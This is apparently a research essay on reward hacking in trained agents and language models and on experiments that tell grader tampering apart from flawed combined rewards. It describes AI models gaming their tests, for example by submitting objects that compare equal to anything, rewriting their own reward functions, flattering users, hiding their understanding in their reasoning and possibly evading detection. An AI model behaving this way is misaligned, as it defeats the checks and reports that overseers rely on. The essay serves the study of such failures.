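As a check, researchers tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to hack their rewards. For one, based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for the other, based on Kimi K2.5. So training a model to exploit rewards may or may not make it a strong reward-seeker, and its motive can't be inferred from the exploit alone.

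Højmark and colleagues also cite a figure from Anthropic, whose monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. A model can be aware of a grader without exploiting it, and the figure does not show which rewards were involved.

### What outsiders cannot check

All these reports depend heavily on information from the developers. For the GPT-4o update, only OpenAI knows the reward signals, their weights and the results of the individual tests. It also had an interest in how people understood the failure, since it is easier for a company to admit that several good changes interacted badly than that it rewarded flattery. OpenAI may well be right, and it did volunteer that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but nobody outside the company can check its explanation.

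Outside evaluators are more independent, within limits. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI did not pay Wijk and colleagues, who worked at its offices, but it could redact non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

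A lack of reported misbehaviour would not be reassuring. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected overt misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol and told METR about it. It might worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they could have learned to evade detection.

Some pressure for disclosure now comes from outside the companies. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of US states has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including sycophancy. METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, one question for them is whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

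Four kinds of disclosure would help most with the choice between tampering and composition:

- The reward signals and their weights before and after a change, including any rescaling that alters how much each signal really counts.
- The score that each signal gives to the bad behaviour and to an acceptable answer to the same prompt.
- The behaviour of models trained with one change left out and, where practical, on one signal alone.
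- The parts of the grading process that the developer had declared off limits before training, and how often the model altered one of them. Such a count needn't reveal how any exploit worked.

For GPT-4o, the scores would probably be the easiest to produce. If OpenAI has kept the old reward signals, it could use each one to score answers from the sycophantic version and the version it replaced, without training anything new. If the thumbs signal gave the sycophantic answers higher scores and the primary signal didn't, the case for a bad component would be much stronger. Misalignment by composition would remain possible, because a model trained only on a signal that scores flattery above candour can still behave acceptably.

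## Tests that tell the two explanations apart

A developer who still has the reward components and can train a few more agents can learn much more than an outsider reading an incident report. The developer can often tell from the scores of recorded episodes whether the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour and, if so, whether it would still do so without tampering. Finding out how training came to produce the exploit takes new training runs.

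### What pays

Call the exploit E and the intended behaviour I. Each reward component i has a weight aᵢ. Write Gᵢ for its observed return and Cᵢ for its clean return, which is what it would have paid for the same episodes without any tampering. Tampering adds the difference, Tᵢ = Gᵢ − Cᵢ. The gap in composite return between E and I then splits into two parts:

Σ aᵢ[Gᵢ(E) − Gᵢ(I)] = Σ aᵢ[Cᵢ(E) − Cᵢ(I)] + Σ aᵢ[Tᵢ(E) − Tᵢ(I)]

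The returns in this example are invented, but the weights come from the NetHack oracle task. The intended behaviour involves no tampering, so all of its return is clean.

| Component | Weight | E, observed | E, clean | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reward | 0.1 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Task reward | 10 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 153 | 3 | 54 |

The exploit's return is 153 − 54 = 99 higher than the intended behaviour's. Tampering adds 153 − 3 = 150 to the exploit's return. Without tampering, the exploit's return would be 54 − 3 = 51 lower than the intended behaviour's, so its advantage depends on tampering.

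If the clean part of the gap is positive, the reward is flawed even without tampering. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, the agent gets more reward by staying at the instrumental goal than by moving on, and no tampering is involved, so the whole gap is clean. But this doesn't establish misalignment by composition, because an agent trained only on the bonus for the instrumental goal would stay there too.

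Both parts can be positive. Blocking the tampering then narrows the gap but leaves the exploit ahead.

If the total gap is negative, the reward favours the intended behaviour and the learner is at fault. Metoyer's agents with the reset are an example, since solving the task would have given them more reward.

A gap that comes from tampering doesn't rule out composition either. In the earlier example of three policies, A earned 10 and 2 on two components, B earned 2 and 10, and C earned 7 on both, so C won at equal weights by 7 to 6. Suppose C's 7 on component 2 came from a falsified reading and its clean return there was 0. Its clean total would be 3.5, below the 6 that A and B earned, so C wins only by tampering. It also wins only when the components are added together, because A beats it on component 1 and B beats it on component 2.

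The invented task returns resemble the NetHack case. An agent that hallucinates a 50-point oracle in 30% of its games earns 15 points on average, and one that walks to the real oracle in 10% of its games earns 5. The 30% is roughly what Klissarov and colleagues report, but the 10% is made up. The exploit's clean return could match that of walking only if the agent collected 500 more points of intrinsic reward by using the exploit than by walking. A message two standard deviations above the average gives an intrinsic reward of 2 the first time it appears, so the agent would need 250 more such messages. If walking succeeded in only 1% of games, 25 more would be enough.

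Klissarov and colleagues don't report intrinsic returns for this task. One could get them by using the agent from oracle-sober as I, and scoring its games and the hallucinating agent's games with the original rewards. The choice of I matters because almost any exploit looks good compared with an incompetent agent. The fairest comparison is with the best known acceptable behaviour, with returns calculated using the same discount factor as in training.

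We can't use the split to decide whether an exploit counts as tampering. Someone who thinks the designers built the oracle check to detect a symbol would count all 15 points as clean, bringing the clean part to 99. So the calculation is only useful once the designers have written down the conditions they relied on. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna include such conditions in their definition of tampering.

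### When nobody can measure clean return

Clean return is easiest to measure when researchers introduce the flaw themselves. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses an environment with a known gap between the proxy and the intended reward, so researchers can measure a remedy's effect on that gap exactly.

In NetHack the clean task return is nearly as easy to compute, because the game shows whether the agent is hallucinating. The clean intrinsic reward may be harder to compute. If hallucination also changes the names of monsters in the messages, Llama's reward is based on false input too, and someone would have to reconstruct what the messages would have said without hallucination.

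It is easy to compare the wrong scores in programming tasks, even though a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on a reward from an incomplete set of tests. The set-up left three ways to cheat, one of which was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests served as the gold standard.

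The clean return is the score a program would get on the same incomplete tests if it couldn't interfere with them, while the gold score is its score on the complete tests. Suppose a program honestly passes all the incomplete tests but only 40% of the complete ones. Its observed and clean scores are both 1, and its gold score is 0.4. The difference of 0.6 comes from weak tests and shouldn't be counted as tampering. Beigi and colleagues use a separate category, "narrow-honest", for programs that do well on the incomplete tests but only partly satisfy the complete ones.

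The clean value of some rewards can't be recovered. If a chatbot has flattered a user for months, nobody knows how that user would have rated its answers without the flattery. Rewards that depend on other samples are also harder to correct. GRPO, for example, scores each answer against the rest of its group, so correcting one false reward changes the advantage of every answer in the group.

A bound can be enough when an exact figure isn't available. In the invented example, the clean part is positive only if the exploit's clean task return exceeds 5.1, so an investigator who can show that the return lies between 0 and 3 knows that the clean part is not positive.

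### Crossing the reward with the channel

The next step is to find out which training conditions produce the exploit by training agents on each reward component alone and on the sum, both with the tampering channel open and with it secured. Two components give six conditions. In the table, the "suspect component" is the one whose channel the agent may be able to tamper with.

| Training condition | Tampering, one component is enough | Conflict without tampering | Tampering that pays only in the sum |
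|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect component alone, open | Exploit | No exploit | No exploit |
| Suspect component alone, secured | No exploit | No exploit | No exploit |
| Other component alone, open or secured | No exploit | No exploit | No exploit |
| Sum, open | Exploit | Exploit | Exploit |
| Sum, secured | No exploit | Exploit | No exploit |

These predictions assume agents that are able to carry out the exploit. An incompetent agent won't exploit the suspect component even if that component pays for it handsomely. The results then look like the last column although the first one is right. That is the problem with the NetHack results:

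| Training reward | Original oracle check | Oracle-sober |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | No success | Little or no success |
| Llama's reward alone | No success, by D'Oro's account; hallucination rate not reported | The same training, scored differently |
| Sum | About 30% success, mostly by hallucinating | Lower success; no inspection of games reported |
| Task reward alone, competent agent | Empty | Empty |

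Llama's reward doesn't depend on either version of the check, and Klissarov and colleagues let agents trained only on that reward keep playing after they reach the goal. A single agent can therefore fill both cells in that row. Counting the games in which it passes the original check but fails the sober one would show how often it hallucinates an oracle by accident.

Letting these agents keep playing after they succeed introduces a small confounder. In the original oracle task, success ends the game, so the agents trained on the sum differed from those trained on Llama's reward in both the reward and the stopping rule.

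Metoyer's experiments cover a different part of the grid. They test the task reward alone and the sum with and without a working reset, but not satiation alone. Africa and Ting test a single reward with the channel open and with it secured, so their experiments don't cover the sum. No published study appears to have tested competent agents in all six cells.

Securing the channel should change nothing else, which is difficult. In the honest condition, Africa and Ting still ask the model for a grade but ignore it, so the model's task stays the same. Blocking an action or changing the display can affect learning in other ways. In one test in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, a purely visual change from 1 supervisor on the screen to 10 made a method for detecting reward hacking less consistent.

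Language-model researchers sometimes train on the components of a reward separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) trained models on a reward for the right elements of an answer, on a reward for the right structure, and on the two combined. The combined reward led to more answers that were exactly correct than either reward alone. The same comparison could also reveal a combination of rewards that does harm.

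*OpenReward* (2025) comes closer to showing a harmful composition. It trains a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, and normally rewards good tool choices only if the judgment is correct. Rewarding tool choices separately led to reward hacking. With the reward for correct judgments alone, the model stopped using tools and performed worse. The reported comparisons don't include a run with the tool reward alone. Such a run might well produce a model that chooses tools carefully but neglects the judgment, in which case the tool reward would be bad by itself.

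A task reward can also fail when used alone. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent trained only on the accuracy of its answers collapsed into calling its tools over and over, while an agent trained on a plain sum of accuracy and auxiliary rewards did not. The runs that remove one component at a time aren't all finished, so they can't yet show which auxiliary reward prevents the collapse.

### Why a run may show no exploit

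Even a capable agent may never come across an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a planted way to cheat and a memory of earlier games. Models often needed several games to find the cheat, and they cheated much more often once they had used it. A single game would therefore be a poor test of whether a model is willing to cheat. In a training experiment, researchers can reduce this problem by starting some episodes one step away from the exploit.

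Training may also end before a model has learned to hack its reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models trained on easier programming problems hacked their rewards less. These models might just have been learning to hack more slowly, so the researchers doubled the training from 400 to 800 steps. The rate of hacking hardly changed, which makes slow learning an unlikely explanation.

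Longer training can reverse a good result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trained new agents from scratch with reward functions that a repair method had corrected. Extra training improved the results in a simulated pandemic, but in a glucose-monitoring task, training for much longer than during the repair made them worse.

Each condition also needs several random seeds, because an exploit may appear in only some training runs. If it appears in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that five runs will all miss it, and a 4% chance that nine will. A design with six conditions and nine seeds per condition needs 54 runs, which take little compute in a grid world but a lot for a large language model.

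Removing a component also makes the total reward smaller, which can change how an agent learns. *TIER* (2026), which trains language models to use several tools in sequence, controls for this by redistributing the missing component's weight among the others and rescaling the total. Removing a component can also create an exploit as well as end one. Without the component that rewards correctly formed tool calls, the model in *TIER* sent most queries to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, and collected reward for running them while answering incorrectly.

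Finally, the rate of tampering needs a baseline. Metoyer's registered rule called an agent a "tamper-looper" if it pressed the reset more than five times per episode, and all 80 DoorKey agents with a free reset met that threshold. But a random agent would press it about 91 times in a full episode. Metoyer concludes that the label mostly reflects episode length.

### Sweeping the weights

If the components conflict, the exploit is the best policy only within a range of weights. In the example with policies A, B and C, C is best only at intermediate weights. If one component alone is enough to make the exploit the best policy, raising that component's weight never makes another policy better.

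The invented NetHack-like returns fit the second pattern. With the intrinsic weight fixed at 0.1 and a task weight of a, E's return exceeds I's by 10a − 1, so the exploit scores higher at every task weight above 0.1. The clean part of that gap is −1 − 5a, which is negative at every positive task weight, so the exploit would never score higher without tampering.

Trained agents may not follow these patterns. An agent may need the intrinsic reward to learn the skills for the exploit, even though the exploit earns task reward. When the task reward dominates, the agent no longer learns those skills and the exploit disappears. A sweep would then show the exploit only in the middle, as conflict predicts. If the exploit survives at an end where only one component counts, that component is enough to produce it.

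The sweep should also keep the overall size of the reward constant, because doubling both weights leaves the optimal policy the same but can change the size of the learner's updates.

Nobody appears to have published such a sweep for the oracle task. *OpenReward* tried two weights for its tool reward, 0.5 and 1, and found no significant difference in performance. Two nearby values can show that a result is stable, but they are weak evidence of what happens at the ends of the sweep.

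### Removing a component after training

A better way to distinguish conflict from supplied skill is to let the agent acquire the skill first. An experimenter can train it on the sum until it exploits its reward, then remove the added component and continue training on the other, with the channel still open.

Suppose the agent has learned C, and the researchers remove component 1. In the original example, C earns 7 on component 2 and B earns 10, so further training should move the agent towards B and the exploit should fade. In the supplied-skill version, C earns 12 on component 2, more than B, so the exploit should persist. It should also persist with the invented NetHack-like figures, because the exploit earns 15 on the task reward alone and the intended behaviour earns 5.

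An exploit could persist just because the agent never tries anything else and so can't discover that B earns more reward. Repeating the test with a competent agent that doesn't start out using the exploit can check for this. If both agents end up exploiting the remaining reward, that reward favours the exploit. If each keeps doing what it did before, the test shows only that the learner doesn't explore enough.

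Fading can also be misleading, because without the intrinsic reward the NetHack agent might forget how to survive for thousands of turns and lose the exploit along with its other skills. Researchers would need to track how long the agent survives and continue training another copy on the full sum of rewards for comparison. A third copy could train on random rewards, as in one of Beigi and colleagues' training conditions, to show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind.

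A low rate of exploitation after the component is removed is hard to interpret. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Denison and others in which language models trained on increasingly gameable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions, in less than 1% of cases. Retraining the models on better behaviour didn't eliminate this. Exploitation that persists in this way shows that training is slow to erase a behaviour, not that the current reward favours it. An increase in exploitation after the component is removed would be stronger evidence that the current reward favours the exploit.

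Nobody appears to have published the removal test for a composite reward. The closest work is by Beigi and colleagues, who switched the reward partway through training. Visible hacking fell when they replaced the flawed reward with the gold one, and quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. This shows that the behaviour depended on what was rewarded. But they replaced the flawed reward itself, whereas the removal test keeps the suspect reward and removes the one combined with it.

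### Which fix works

A successful fix supports one explanation only if it would have failed under the other. Most fixes would work under both. As earlier examples showed, lowering a weight, adding a penalty or improving a rule can each stop an exploit, whether or not the exploit involves tampering.

A more informative test is to secure the reward channel against tampering without changing the reward for honest behaviour. If the exploit can earn high reward without tampering, it should persist. If it disappears in several runs with competent agents, it probably depended on tampering.

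Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits that call for changing the reward from exploits that call for changing the environment. They describe the boundary as fuzzy, because the reward and the environment's constraints together specify the task. In NetHack, for example, the designers could stop the exploit either by adding a condition to the oracle check or by removing every hallucinogen from the dungeon. Since either change would work, the success of one wouldn't show whether the problem lay in the reward or the environment.

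Developers often apply several fixes at once. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models working on software tasks found the correct code in the project's history or in leftover copies. The developers removed these leaks, and also isolated the test files and restored them so that a model's edits couldn't affect its score. The first fix addresses copying, which leaves the grader intact, and the second addresses tampering with the grader. Both are sensible, but if cheating falls afterwards, nobody can tell how much each fix contributed.

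A failed fix is also ambiguous, because it may have missed the mechanism. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) repeatedly patched simulated systems of rules while a model searched them for loopholes. Many patches addressed only the visible wording of the reward. Later outputs looked more compliant but often used the same exploit. Beigi and colleagues found that when they closed some openings in the tests, models moved to those that remained. An exploit that survives one patch may therefore still be tampering.

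### Signs of what the agent aims at

Knowing an agent's aim doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations, because an agent that deliberately seeks reward will exploit a bad combination of rewards as readily as it will tamper with its reward, and an agent that has only learned a habit can also do either.

Language models can at least write out their reasoning. In one example from Beigi and colleagues, a model had to sort a list. At training step 20 it solved the problem honestly. At step 40 it submitted the object that compares equal to anything, and its reasoning presented this as a proper solution. It used the same exploit at steps 80 and 140, but its stated reasons changed. By step 80 the reasoning expressed doubt, and at step 140 it stated that the trick would pass the tests without solving the problem.

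The reasoning also leaves things out. Beigi and colleagues had other language models look for signs that the model understood the gap between the tests and the task, both in the reasoning it wrote during training and in its answers to direct questions about a given program. The answers showed more of these signs. A model that says nothing about an exploit may therefore still understand it.

Direct questions may prompt an analysis that played no part in writing the program. The researchers partly addressed this by identifying patterns in the model's internal activity that went with its answers. Suppressing those patterns reduced hacking while largely preserving the model's coding ability, which suggests the understanding did affect behaviour. However, the experiments involve a single flawed reward, so they don't test composition.

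The model's actions are usually better evidence of the type of exploit than its reasoning. If it submits an object that defeats every comparison, the code shows this regardless of the model's reasoning.

Researchers can also watch what the agent does when tampering no longer increases its reward. An agent that aims at reward has a reason to stop, while one acting from habit may continue. But the agent needs a way to learn about the change. If researchers moved the hallucinating NetHack agent to oracle-sober without further training, it would probably keep eating yellow molds whatever it was aiming at, because it couldn't see from the screen that the check had changed. Researchers can tell a language model about such a change, or train it on documents that describe one.

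Further training can also supply the information, but old behaviour may persist. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, more than the optimal policy gained from a reset on the small grid, 7 of Metoyer's 20 agents still pressed the button at least once per episode. Those presses could be habit or random exploration, so they are poor evidence of an aim.

Good behaviour under a secured channel is also weak evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable AI that had no chance to tamper during training might later work out where its rewards came from and act quite differently once it could control them. The rebound that Beigi and colleagues observed is a milder version of this problem, in models that had already learned to cheat. Researchers have to open the channel again to find out whether an agent would still exploit its reward if it could.
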